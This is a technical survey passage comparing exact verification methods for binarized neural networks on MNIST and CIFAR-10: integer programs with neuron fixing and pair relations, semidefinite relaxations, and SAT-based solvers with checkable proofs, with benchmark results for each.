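Kim and Luedtke adapted this idea from *Deep neural networks and mixed integer linear optimization* (Fischetti and Jo, 2018). Fischetti and Jo worked through ReLU networks layer by layer. For each neuron, they removed the later layers and the other neurons in the same layer, then solved two integer programs to find how far the neuron's weighted sum can rise above zero and fall below it. These bounds replace the solver's looser ones in the big-M constraints, and the programs for each neuron use the tighter bounds already found for earlier layers. If the sum can't rise above zero, or can't fall below it, the neuron's binary variable becomes a constant.

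The tests used very small MNIST networks. For each of 100 images, the solver CPLEX had 300 seconds to find the smallest ℓ₁ change that would make the network choose a prescribed wrong digit, with a score at least 20% above every other digit's. The times are arithmetic means, with time-outs counted as 300 seconds.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Solved, original bounds | Solved, tightened bounds | Time, original (s) | Time, tightened (s) |
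|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 97 | 100 | 48.2 | 7.5 |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 64 | 100 | 158.5 | 12.1 |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 98 | 263.0 | 43.9 |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 7 | 67 | 290.9 | 171.1 |

The times exclude bound tightening, which took 4,913 seconds for the last network. A limit of one second per bound reduced this to 73 seconds, and CPLEX still solved 57 of the 100 instances. Fischetti and Jo could also reuse the bounds for every image, because they computed them with each pixel free to take any value from black to white.

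Because their fixings depend on the image and on ε, Kim and Luedtke have to recompute them for every instance. However, far more neurons are constant near one image than over all possible images. Their test is also much simpler, since it involves one layer at a time rather than the whole network up to the neuron being tested.

The test either fixes a neuron's output to a constant or leaves it unchanged, because the range of a binary output can't be tightened slightly. Kim and Luedtke don't reuse the largest and smallest values of S that the test calculates, but these could replace UB and LB in the big-M constraints of the free neurons, much as Khalil and colleagues calculate their bounds from the image and ε.

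### Four relations between two neurons

Two free neurons in the same layer may still depend on each other. Write x_i and x_k for their outputs, which are inputs to the next layer. Kim and Luedtke look for four relations, each of which excludes one of the four possible output pairs:

| Relation | Excluded pair (x_i, x_k) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x_i + x_k ≤ 1 | (1, 1) | the two are never both on |
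| x_i + x_k ≥ 1 | (0, 0) | at least one is on |
| x_i ≤ x_k | (1, 0) | if i is on, so is k |
| x_k ≤ x_i | (0, 1) | if k is on, so is i |

The pair hull also contains relations of this kind, such as the one for neurons with opposite weights, but only those that follow from the weights alone. Here the fixings make many more available.

To check the first relation, Theorem 6 uses a small integer program that maximises neuron i's sum, S_i, over the outer approximation of the previous layer, with neuron k held on by the constraint S_k ≥ R_k. If the maximum is at most R_i, neuron i must be off whenever k is on, so the relation holds. The other three checks minimise S_i instead, reverse the constraint on S_k, or do both.

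These programs need no big-M constraints because neither neuron's output is a variable. Neuron k's output is fixed by assumption, so one ordinary inequality describes it, and neuron i's sum is the objective. Only the constraints of the outer approximation represent the earlier layers.

For example, let two neurons each have the same 100 inputs, no zero weights and zero bias. Of these inputs, 80 are constant and 20 are free. The neurons' weights agree on ten of the free inputs and differ on the other ten. Each neuron needs 50 inputs pushing it towards 1, and the constant inputs provide 34, so it needs 16 more. Either neuron alone can get 16 from the free inputs, but for both to output 1 they need 32 between them. A free input can count for both neurons if their weights on it agree, but for only one if they differ, so the free inputs supply at most 2 · 10 + 10 = 30. The neurons therefore cannot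 both output 1, which gives x_i + x_k ≤ 1.

If all the free inputs are ½ in the LP, the big-M constraints let each output reach 0.88, for a total of 1.76. Single-neuron cuts lower the limit to 0.625 each, or 1.25 in total. The new relation lowers the total to 1.

A count of this kind is enough for every check where the outer approximation consists only of fixings. If the approximation also includes relations among the inputs, the check is an integer program. The program can be hard in theory, since choosing as many outputs as possible when certain pairs exclude each other is the NP-hard independent set problem, but in these networks it has at most a few hundred variables. The solver can also stop early, either when its upper bound drops to the threshold, which proves the relation, or when it finds a pattern above the threshold, which ends the attempt to prove it. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon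 Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) uses a similar early stop for ReLU neurons.

ReLU verifiers had used such relations before. In *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) derived the same four relations between the on and off states of neurons in one layer, and others between neurons in consecutive layers. Their verifier searched for these relations during branch and bound, when the solver had decided the states of some neurons. In a test on 100 MNIST images, relations within layers reduced the mean time from 38.2 to 33.0 seconds, and both kinds together reduced it to 25.8 seconds. These means cover only the images that every tested variant could solve. The ReLU hull cuts of Anderson and colleagues reduced the mean only to 36.0 seconds, but with them the solver also solved the two images that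 it could not solve with big-M alone, which it did not do with both kinds of relations. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) applies the idea to two copies of a ReLU network, one for an input and one for its perturbed version.

### Two phases and a stored sample

Fixings take little computation and pair relations take much more, so Kim and Luedtke's algorithm tries the fixings first:

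1. Fix as many neurons as possible, layer by layer, with the formula and the counting rule.
2. Add the fixings to the single program and let Gurobi process only the first node. If that answers the verification question, stop.
3. Otherwise go through the layers again, looking for pair relations and for further fixings that the relations in earlier layers make possible.
4. Add everything to the program and run the full branch-and-bound search.

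The 69,700 pairs in the largest network give 278,800 candidate relations before any fixing. Solving an integer program for each would take too long, so the algorithm keeps a sample of output patterns for every layer. The sample starts with the patterns that the original image produces. The first-layer tests give two extreme images for each neuron, and the first phase adds the patterns these images produce. The second phase adds patterns from solutions to the small integer programs. If a stored pattern violates a candidate, the candidate would fail its check, so the algorithm skips the check.

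The algorithm also uses the sample to score the remaining candidates. For x_i + x_k ≤ 1, the score is the share of stored patterns with x_i = 0 plus the share with x_k = 0. If neuron i is off in 95% of the sample and neuron k in 90%, the score is 1.85 out of 2. Two neurons that are each off in half the sample score only 1, even if no stored pattern has both on, and their inequality is more likely to fail on a pattern missing from the sample. The algorithm checks candidates from the highest score down and stops checking the layer after 100 failures in a row.

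Kim and Luedtke don't look for pair relations in the first hidden layer. Each neuron there takes all 784 pixels as input, and ε is small by comparison, so an attacker can usually find enough pixels that push both neurons in the desired directions and use the entire allowance on those. If each neuron can reach a given output alone, the two can therefore usually reach those outputs together.

### Results on the nine networks

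The test uses the same images, time limits and search for hard values of ε as before. It covers 445 instances that all compared methods attempted. Times and node counts are shifted geometric means. The remaining gap in the last row comes from separate runs in which the solver had to find the exact maximum.

| | No additions | Fixing | Fixing and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to derive the constraints (s) | 0 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
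| Verification time (s) | 211.7 | 40.6 | 25.5 |
| Nodes | 9,228 | 78 | 7.3 |
| Instances solved within the hour | 376 | 388 | 431 |
| Time for the exact maximum (s) | 298.2 | 62.6 | 36.7 |
| Remaining gap | 22.5% | 19.2% | 4.8% |

Fixing alone made the search five times as fast on average but let the solver finish only 12 more instances, so it mostly speeds up instances that the solver could already finish. The pair relations reduced the mean time by less but let the solver finish another 43.

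The tree is now so small that deriving the constraints probably takes much of the total time. Seven seconds is long for the simple arithmetic of the first phase. Kim and Luedtke wrote their programs in Python, and faster code could probably save some of that time.

The next table separates the networks, with time-outs in brackets. The last three columns give the mean largest ε verified.

| Network | Time, no additions (s) | Time, fixing (s) | Time, fixing and pairs (s) | ε, no additions | ε, fixing | ε, fixing and pairs |
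|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4 (0) | 5.6 (0) | 7.0 (0) | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 2 | 119.6 (0) | 16.8 (0) | 16.2 (0) | 6.48 | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| 3 | 779.5 (10) | 58.4 (4) | 62.7 (4) | 5.45 | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| 4 | 58.4 (2) | 15.2 (2) | 11.3 (0) | 6.28 | 6.18 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 296.1 (9) | 61.7 (7) | 30.1 (1) | 6.35 | 6.55 | 7.35 |
| 6 | 612.2 (13) | 130.4 (12) | 56.3 (2) | 4.30 | 4.43 | 5.45 |
| 7 | 267.8 (12) | 84.3 (12) | 36.1 (4) | 5.06 | 5.29 | 6.49 |
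| 8 | 582.5 (12) | 119.9 (11) | 36.0 (2) | 3.89 | 3.99 | 5.28 |
| 9 | 1,183.8 (11) | 276.1 (9) | 68.3 (1) | 2.17 | 2.34 | 3.88 |

The pairs made almost no difference on the first three networks, which have two hidden layers. In these networks, the algorithm can find relations only in the last hidden layer, where no later layer can build on them. On the six deeper networks, time-outs fell from 59 to 53 with fixing alone, and to 10 when the pairs were added.

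The LP gaps follow the same pattern. With fixing alone, the gap grew from 33% on the smallest network to 109% on the largest, presumably because each free neuron gives the next layer another undecided input. Adding the pairs kept it between 14% and 32% on all nine networks. On the largest network, the gap was 180% with neither, 109% with fixing alone and 14% with both.

A gap of 14% can be small enough for the solver to finish at the first node, without branching. For example, if the best wrong class always scores below the correct one by at least 20% of the largest possible score difference, an LP bound that is 14% too high is still below zero.

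As in the comparison with the per-class programs, the averages leave out the larger values of ε that only the strongest method reached, so they probably understate its advantage.

### Why the norm matters

On network 5, Kim and Luedtke repeated the test with the other two norms, and fixing had very different effects:

| Norm and method | Time (s) | Solved | Nodes | LP gap | Mean largest ε verified |
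|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, no additions | 98.6 | 38 of 49 | 1,298 | 153.4% | 0.026 |
| ℓ∞, fixing | 100.6 | 37 of 49 | 1,265 | 103.4% | 0.025 |
| ℓ∞, fixing and pairs | 44.9 | 44 of 49 | 17.8 | 35.2% | 0.032 |
| ℓ₂, no additions | 1,215.6 | 12 of 22 | 9,844 | 165.1% | 0.051 |
| ℓ₂, fixing | 9.3 | 22 of 22 | 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.247 |
| ℓ₂, fixing and pairs | 10.3 | 22 of 22 | 0.7 | 2.9% | 0.312 |

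Under ℓ∞, fixing lowered the LP gap by 50 percentage points but saved no time. Kim and Luedtke don't explain why, but a likely reason is that Gurobi finds the same fixings itself. Before branching, solvers routinely use the range of each variable to calculate the largest and smallest values each constraint can take. Under ℓ∞, each pixel varies independently within its own range, so this calculation gives the exact extremes of a first-layer sum. The fixings then carry over to later layers just as in the counting rule. The reported LP gap would still improve if Kim and Luedtke measured it before the solver simplified the program.

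Under the other norms, the pixels share one allowance, which their separate ranges don't reflect. With ε = 1 under ℓ₁, any single pixel may change from black to white, so a calculation from separate ranges identifies almost no neurons as constant. Under ℓ₂ with the starting value ε = 1/32, each pixel alone may change by seven grey levels, and separate ranges would let all 784 do so at once, moving a first-layer sum by 43. The shared allowance lets at most 63 pixels change by one level each, which moves the sum by less than 0.5. Nearly every first-layer neuron is then constant, which leaves little to search.

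Fixing also removes an oddity in the earlier results, where the quadratic program verified a smaller ℓ₂ distance than the ℓ₁ results on the same network implied. With fixing and pairs, the direct ℓ₂ search reaches 0.312, which is larger than the ℓ₂ distance of about 0.26 implied by the ℓ₁ result of 7.35.

The 22 instances in the ℓ₂ rows are easy for both new methods, since they include only values of ε that were also tried with the weaker methods. On the 49 instances common to both new methods, however, the pairs reduced the mean time from 66.3 to 41.5 seconds and raised the number solved from 35 to 42.

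### Where pairs fall short

Some dependencies involve three or more neurons. Suppose a layer can produce the patterns (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) but not (1, 1, 1). Any two of the neurons can be on together, so no pair relation excludes (1, 1, 1), but the inequality x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2 does.

The same problem arises with any three reachable patterns. Taking the majority value in each position gives a new pattern. For any two positions, at least one of the three original patterns matches the new one in both, so every valid pair relation must allow the new pattern, even if no allowed image produces it. Kim and Luedtke suggest inequalities with more variables as future work. Each group of three neurons has eight output combinations that an inequality could exclude, so a layer of 100 neurons would have about 1.3 million candidates, compared with 19,800 for pairs.

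The method has also been tested only on fully connected MNIST networks with at most 1,100 hidden neurons, using ten images for each network. The changes it verifies are small as well. On the largest network, the ℓ₁ distance of 3.88 is less than changing four pixels from black to white. As ε grows, more neurons become free and fewer relations hold, so both kinds of constraint weaken. Convolutional networks might suit the method better in one respect, because pair relations could be more common in their first layer. Each neuron there depends on only a small patch of the image, so an attacker has fewer pixels with which to push two neurons at once.

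Deriving the constraints again for every ε also repeats work. A fixing or relation that holds for one ε holds for every smaller one, because the set of allowed images shrinks. If an allowed image produces a pattern, that pattern remains reachable when ε grows and still rules out the same candidate fixings and relations. A search for the largest verifiable ε could therefore reuse constraints when it lowers ε and patterns when it raises ε. Kim and Luedtke propose sharing information between such related instances for counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that gives an input a chosen different class.

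## Replacing the linear relaxation: semidefinite bounds and SAT solvers

Cuts, fixings and pair relations all improve the same method, in which a solver calculates an LP bound and branches if the bound is too weak. Two other approaches don't use the LP. Yang and colleagues calculate a bound from a semidefinite program, which accounts for products of variables. SAT solvers use logical deduction instead of calculating a bound.

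### The sign function as a product

Yang and colleagues use neuron outputs y of −1 or +1. For a neuron with affine sum a, they write the sign function as

y² = 1 and y·a ≥ 0.

The equation restricts y to −1 and +1, and the inequality makes y and a agree in sign. If a = 0, y can take either value, as in the big-M constraints without rounding. The ℓ∞ limit on a pixel becomes (x_j − x̄_j)² ≤ ε². The program minimises the correct class's lead over a wrong class, so a lower bound above zero proves that the wrong class can't win.

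This quadratic program is exact and therefore still NP-hard. The relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and arranges these in a matrix M, with an extra row and column for the original variables. If the entries were true products, vᵀMv would be a square for every vector v and so never negative, which is the definition of a positive semidefinite matrix. The semidefinite program (SDP) requires M to be positive semidefinite and keeps the linear constraints on its entries, but does not require the entries to be true products. Interior-point solvers can solve SDPs in polynomial time.

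Every matrix that the SDP allows is a table of averages for some random vector. So the relaxation replaces a single state of the network with a random one, whose values can be any real numbers. The constraints only have to hold on average.

### Redundant products

This relaxation can be weaker than the LP. Suppose all three inputs of the majority neuron are +1, so that a = 3. The big-M constraints force y to be 1. The SDP allows y to be −1 or +1 with equal probability, because y² then averages 1 and y·a averages 0. The objective uses the average of y, which is now 0 instead of 1. Yang and colleagues prove that for every network with at least two hidden layers, this SDP gives a worse bound than the LP on some linear objective.

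To repair this, they replace y·a ≥ 0 with two constraints,

(y + 1)a ≥ 0 and (y − 1)a ≥ 0,

and add two more,

(y + 1)(n − s) ≥ 0 and (1 − y)(n + s) ≥ 0,

where n is the number of nonzero weights and s is the sum without the bias b. The last two are redundant for the real network, since s always lies between −n and n. They are not redundant in the relaxation, where the product of y and s is a separate variable. Adding (y − 1)a ≥ 0 to (y + 1)(n − s) ≥ 0 cancels that product and leaves

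y ≥ 2a/(n + b) − 1,

which is the LP's lower bound on y. The other two constraints give its upper bound in the same way, so the improved SDP bound is never worse than that of the unrounded LP.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect on networks with random weights. The plain SDP gave a slightly worse bound than the LP on eight of eleven networks without zero weights. For a network with 500 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the LP gave a lower bound of −77.9, the plain SDP gave −78.6, and the SDP with the redundant products gave −27.2. The last bound took 13 minutes to compute on a server.

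### Why the bound improves

A calculation for the first hidden layer suggests where the improvement comes from. Suppose the layer has 100 neurons with no zero weights, and any two have different weights on exactly half the pixels. Let D be the largest change an allowed perturbation can make to a neuron's sum, and suppose every sum starts D/2 from zero. An attacker can then flip any single neuron.

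If the big-M constraints use bounds calculated for this image and ε, a neuron whose sum is positive has bounds of −D/2 and 3D/2 on that sum. Even at the original image, the neuron's 0/1 output can then drop from 1 to ⅓ in the LP. This can happen in all 100 neurons at once, for a total error of about 67.

In the SDP, the constraint (y − 1)a ≥ 0 and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limit a neuron's error to at most the average squared change in its sum, divided by (D/2)². Because the weight vectors are orthogonal, the squared changes in all 100 sums add up to at most D² on average, so the errors add up to at most 4. A real attacker also can't flip more than four of these neurons at once. The SDP accounts for the pixels that the neurons share. Pair cuts are meant to do this too, but they added almost nothing for neurons whose weights differ on half of their inputs.

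### Semidefinite bounds against exact search

A single matrix for the 784-500-500-10 networks would have 1,785 rows. But neurons interact only with neighbouring layers, so Yang and colleagues can use 1,284 smaller groups of variables instead. Each group contains the first hidden layer and either one pixel or one neuron of the second hidden layer. Splitting the matrix this way doesn't weaken the bound.

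The table adds the SDP to the earlier comparison of the LP with exact search on 100 MNIST images. Gurobi had 600 seconds per image in that comparison. The pixels are continuous, and the times are averages over all 100 images.

| Zero weights | Change per pixel (grey levels) | Proved robust, LP | Proved robust, SDP | Proved robust, exact search | Time, SDP (s) | Time, exact search (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
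| 34% | 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| 34% | 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 94 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| 34% | 1 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 10.8 | 251.9 |
| 34% | 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 38.3 | 428.2 |
| 19% | 0.25 | 14 | 59 | 95 | 12.0 | 2.2 |
| 19% | 0.5 | 0 | 23 | 63 | 42.4 | 220.5 |
| 19% | 0.75 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 139.2 | 455.6 |

The SDP proved robustness for far more images than the LP did, but exact search proved it for the most images in every setting. Exact search also found attacks on 3 to 20 images per setting, which a lower bound can't do.

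Yang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 4.5 times over exact search. This overstates the SDP's advantage, because exact search spent much of its time on images for which the SDP gave no answer. On the images that the SDP proved robust, exact search was faster in five of the seven settings. At a perturbation of one grey level, for example, exact search averaged 1.4 seconds on the 21 such images, compared with 8.2 for the SDP. The SDP is most useful for a few hard images. On the network with fewer zero weights, at a perturbation of 0.75 grey levels, it proved the robustness of two images that Gurobi could not settle within the time limit.

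Yang and colleagues propose using SDP bounds inside branch and bound. At 10.8 seconds per bound, a solver could process only about 55 nodes in ten minutes, which might be enough if the tree is small. Kim and Luedtke's layer-by-layer inequalities reduced their average tree to about seven nodes, but nobody has tested combining them with SDP bounds.

The SDP did better under the ℓ₂ norm. It already contains the squares of the pixels, so a quadratic limit adds little difficulty. On the sparser network it proved 70, 36 and 13 images robust at three increasing distances, compared with 93, 30 and 6 for exact search. At the largest distance it averaged 34 seconds, compared with 556 for exact search. Kim and Luedtke's variable fixing made exact search much faster under this norm, so a solver that used it might narrow the difference.

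The largest test used a CIFAR-10 network with hidden layers of 5,000 and 800 neurons, and pixels could change by a fifth of a grey level. Of the 22 images the network classified correctly, the SDP proved four robust, in 6 to 20 minutes each. Gurobi proved only one of those four robust within an hour, but it found attacks on twelve other images, ten of them in under two seconds. Together, the two methods would have settled 16 of the 22 images.

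### Rounding errors in integer solvers

Numerical tolerances can make even an exact search return a wrong answer. By default, Gurobi accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and it treats a variable within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number as whole. Big-M constraints magnify these errors. If the coefficient of an output u is 784, then u = 0.00001 counts as 0 but still lets the neuron's sum exceed its limit by 0.0078. With 255 grey steps, that is about the whole margin that rounded thresholds provide in the first layer. Errors of this size do no harm in later layers.

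Even an error of 10⁻¹³ in a neuron's sum can flip its output, which can change every later layer. This is why Yang and colleagues gave their integer program a margin of 10⁻⁷ around zero. The margin covers ordinary rounding errors in the sums, but it is smaller than Gurobi's default tolerance, so full protection also requires tightening that tolerance.

A margin also changes the problem slightly. If the program allows either output when a sum falls inside the margin, its proofs of robustness remain valid, but some of the attacks it finds may fail on the real network. If the program forbids sums inside the margin, the attacks are real, but a proof may not cover an input whose sum falls there. Amir, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, use something similar to the second option. When their solver branches on a neuron, it requires the sum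 to be either at least zero or at most −ε′, for a positive constant ε′. The method is exact only if ε′ is small enough.

The SDP bound is easier to check. The solver also returns an expression that writes the correct class's lead minus the bound as a sum of squares plus nonnegative multiples of the constraints. One can expand this expression and enclose the rounding error using interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper limit for every number. Lowering the bound by that error makes it rigorous. The correction will rarely matter, since ten of the eleven images that the SDP proved robust at 1.25 grey levels on the sparser network had bounds above 1.

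In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard point to another source of error. Verifiers for real-valued networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but the networks run in floating point, and researchers have constructed attacks on networks that an exact verifier had declared robust. A BNN with integer thresholds largely avoids this problem because its hidden layers only do integer counting.

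### From thresholds to clauses

Because each neuron's output depends only on a count, BNNs are also suitable for SAT solvers. As in the single-neuron hull, a neuron outputs 1 when at least k of its n inputs push it towards 1, meaning at least k of the p_j are 1. A SAT solver needs this condition as a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables.

Narodytska and colleagues translate the condition with a sequential counter. It uses extra variables r(i, j), which are true when at least j of the first i values are 1. Each one follows from the row before it:

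r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (p_i and r(i − 1, j − 1)).

For the majority neuron, r(2, 1) is "p₁ or p₂" and r(2, 2) is "p₁ and p₂". The output is r(3, 2), which is "r(2, 2) or (p₃ and r(2, 1))". Each of these definitions takes at most four clauses. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 therefore needs up to 5,000 extra variables and 20,000 clauses, whereas an integer program needs two constraints. For a network with 500 hidden neurons, the formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

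Although the formulas are large, SAT solvers can process them quickly. The solver assigns a value to one variable, derives the consequences and continues until it reaches a contradiction. It then works out which assignments caused the contradiction and adds a clause that forbids that combination. The clause applies throughout the search, so it can rule out parts the solver hasn't reached yet. Basic branch and bound doesn't carry over this kind of information from a discarded branch.

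Narodytska and colleagues compared their formulas with integer programming by running the SAT solver Glucose on the clauses and the integer programming solver SCIP on the integer constraints, with a limit of 300 seconds. They used 200 images from MNIST and 200 from each of two variants, one with rotated digits and one with photographic backgrounds. Each pixel could change by up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels. The table gives the number of images settled, either by an attack or by a proof, for each maximum change.

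| Images | SCIP | Glucose | Glucose with a two-part search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 130, 148, 165 | 180, 187, 191 | 171, 181, 188 |
| Rotated digits | 125, 155, 170 | 179, 193, 196 | 197, 198, 198 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 143, 67, 70 | 191, 107, 104 | 191, 119, 116 |

Glucose settled more images than SCIP in all nine cases, with totals of 1,528 and 1,173 out of 1,800. It was also better at proving robustness. For digits with photographic backgrounds, it proved 138 images robust at one grey level and 20 at three, while SCIP proved 96 and 5.

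The two-part search separates the first layer from the rest of the network. The solver uses one formula to find a first-layer output pattern that an allowed image can produce, and another to check whether the remaining layers misclassify it. If they don't, the solver identifies a few outputs in the pattern that are enough to rule out a misclassification, and excludes every pattern that contains them.

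This is the clearest direct comparison between SAT and integer programming on BNNs, but it dates from 2017. The integer program had no variable fixing or pair relations, and SCIP is usually slower than the commercial solver Gurobi. The networks also turned the pixels into binary values before the first layer, which suits a SAT solver.

### Counting without clauses

Jia and Rinard avoid the millions of clauses by building the count into the solver. Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps a running total of each neuron's true and false inputs, and uses it to infer the output from the inputs and the remaining inputs from the output. Once k of the p_j are 1, the output must be 1, and once n − k + 1 are 0, it must be 0. If the output is 1 and n − k of the p_j are already 0, all the others must be 1. A similar rule applies when the output is 0.

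RoundingSat, one of the solvers in Jia and Rinard's comparison, is close to integer programming because it works with linear inequalities in 0/1 variables and also solves LPs during its search. They gave it two inequalities per neuron, which are the same as Kim and Luedtke's rounded big-M constraints for binary inputs. On a convolutional MNIST network, MiniSatCS took 0.66 seconds per image on average, RoundingSat 34 seconds, and ordinary MiniSat with sequential counters 226 seconds. MiniSatCS's advantage was smaller on some harder networks. On a CIFAR-10 network whose neurons had high thresholds, it averaged 206 seconds and RoundingSat 301, and both timed out on some images. Each of these tests used 40 images.

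The fastest results depend on how the networks were trained. Jia and Rinard found that the total share of zero weights affects verification time less than where the zeros are. Two small convolutional MNIST networks had 81% and 84% zero weights and almost the same accuracy. Verification took 756 seconds on average for the network with 16% zero weights in its first layer, and 0.002 seconds for the one with 91%.

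In a larger network, zeros alone were not enough, so Jia and Rinard added a training penalty on high thresholds. A neuron with a low threshold reaches a definite output after only a few inputs are known. In an MNIST network, the mean threshold fell from 148 to 2.7, the mean time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005, and accuracy on unperturbed images from 98.9% to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, a similar speed-up reduced accuracy much more, from 54% to 35%.

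### Proofs that another program can check

A SAT solver's claim that no attack exists could result from a programming error. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Jiong Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built CryptoMiniSat-BNN, a solver that also writes a proof. (Jiong Yang is a different person from Jianting Yang, first author of the paper on semidefinite bounds.) The solver counts inputs much as MiniSatCS does, and whenever a contradiction depends on a neuron's count, it records the reason as a clause.

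These clauses are closely related to convex-hull cuts. Suppose the majority neuron outputs 0 and x₁ = 1, so x₂ must be 0. The solver's reason for this is the clause "not x₁, or not x₂, or u". In 0/1 variables, the clause is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 + u, which is one of the inequalities of the neuron's hull. In general, each reason clause contains the output and either k or n − k + 1 inputs, and it matches the hull inequality for that subset of inputs. The solver generates a clause only when a contradiction depends on it, and it has no LP for the clause to slow down.

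A second program fills in details of the proof, and a third checks every step. Yang, Tan and colleagues formally verified this checker down to its machine code, so nobody has to trust the solver. During development, the checks exposed a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN. The solver sometimes reversed the inputs of a count without updating the records it used to decide when to raise the total, which led it to false conclusions. This bug would have been hard to find with conventional testing.

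They tested the solver on 125 robust instances from an existing benchmark, with a limit of 500 seconds.

| Solver | Solved | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 | 124 |
| RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| CaDiCaL (clauses only) | 77 | 77 |

On instances that both solved, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was on average three times as fast as RoundingSat and 26 times as fast as CaDiCaL. With proof checking included, it was 18 times as fast as RoundingSat, because RoundingSat's proofs, which use linear inequalities, took much longer to check. Without proofs, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS on the full benchmark of 960 instances.

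The solver can also estimate how many adversarial inputs exist, which can't be read from the single optimum of an integer program. It adds random parity constraints, each of which removes about half of the solutions, until few enough remain to list. It then doubles that number once for each constraint added. With the settings in the test, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability. Yang, Tan and colleagues obtained checked estimates for 827 of the 960 instances, compared with 41 for a method that uses only clauses.

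The proofs start from the logical formula, so they would not reveal a mistake in translating the trained network into that formula. The translation still has to be trusted or checked separately.

### Which perturbations each method can handle

SAT solvers need discrete inputs. Jia and Rinard rounded MNIST pixels to multiples of 0.61 in most of their tests, which leaves three grey levels. With ε = 0.1, a black pixel can't change level, and most of an MNIST image is black background. Yang, Tan and colleagues used black-and-white inputs and limited the number of pixels that may flip. Narodytska and colleagues' encoding allows any linear limit on changes to the input, which excludes ℓ₂.

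Integer programs can handle all three norms, with grey levels or continuous pixels. The SDP handles continuous pixels and was relatively strong under ℓ₂. Amir and colleagues' method also accepts continuous pixels, and it can verify networks that are only partly binarised. It settled 458 of 500 queries on a small MNIST network, with a limit of 5,000 seconds on eight processor cores. Switching off its LP-based bound tightening slightly increased that number, so computing better bounds did not save time overall there either.

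Zero weights speed up the SDP as well as the SAT solvers. At a perturbation of a quarter of a grey level, the SDP took 3.6 seconds on the network with 34% zero weights and 12 seconds on the one with 19%. None of these studies tested an integer program on the very sparse, low-threshold networks that made MiniSatCS so fast, so integer programs might also run faster on them.

### No common benchmark

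The tests overlap too little to rank the methods:

| Method | Networks | Perturbations tested | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Luedtke, integer program | MNIST, 200 to 1,100 hidden neurons | ℓ₁, ℓ∞ and ℓ₂, 255 grey steps | other integer programs |
| Yang and colleagues, SDP | MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1,000 and 5,800 hidden neurons | ℓ∞ and ℓ₂, continuous pixels | LP, Gurobi |
| Narodytska and colleagues, clauses | MNIST and variants, 500 hidden neurons | ℓ∞, binarised inside the network | SCIP |
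| Jia and Rinard, MiniSatCS | MNIST and CIFAR-10, mostly convolutional | ℓ∞, rounded pixels | MiniSat, Z3, RoundingSat |
| Yang, Tan and colleagues, CryptoMiniSat-BNN | existing BNN benchmark, various sizes | number of flipped pixels | CaDiCaL, RoundingSat, MiniSatCS |
| Amir and colleagues, SMT | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, some partly binarised | ℓ∞, continuous pixels | variants of the same method |

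Amir and colleagues explicitly leave a comparison with SAT solvers to future work.

The integer program and MiniSatCS can be compared indirectly through a shared baseline. Jia and Rinard quote published mean times of 5.47 and 7.12 seconds for verifying a real-valued MNIST network at ε = 0.1 and 0.3, and Lazarus and Kochenderfer's table gives the same two means for their full-precision network. At these values of ε, Lazarus and Kochenderfer's integer program for a BNN took 0.223 and 0.194 seconds. MiniSatCS took 0.016 and 0.015 seconds, nearly all of it to build the formula. MiniSatCS was about 13 times faster, but the networks, the computers and the treatment of grey pixels all differed.

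A fair test of the two solvers would not be hard to set up, because Kim and Luedtke used an MNIST network with the same hidden layer sizes as Jia and Rinard's (500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons). But Kim and Luedtke verified theirs under ℓ₁, while Jia and Rinard used ℓ∞ and a network with only 18,000 nonzero parameters out of about 620,000. Running both solvers on both networks, with the same norm and grey levels, would separate the effect of the solver from that of the training.
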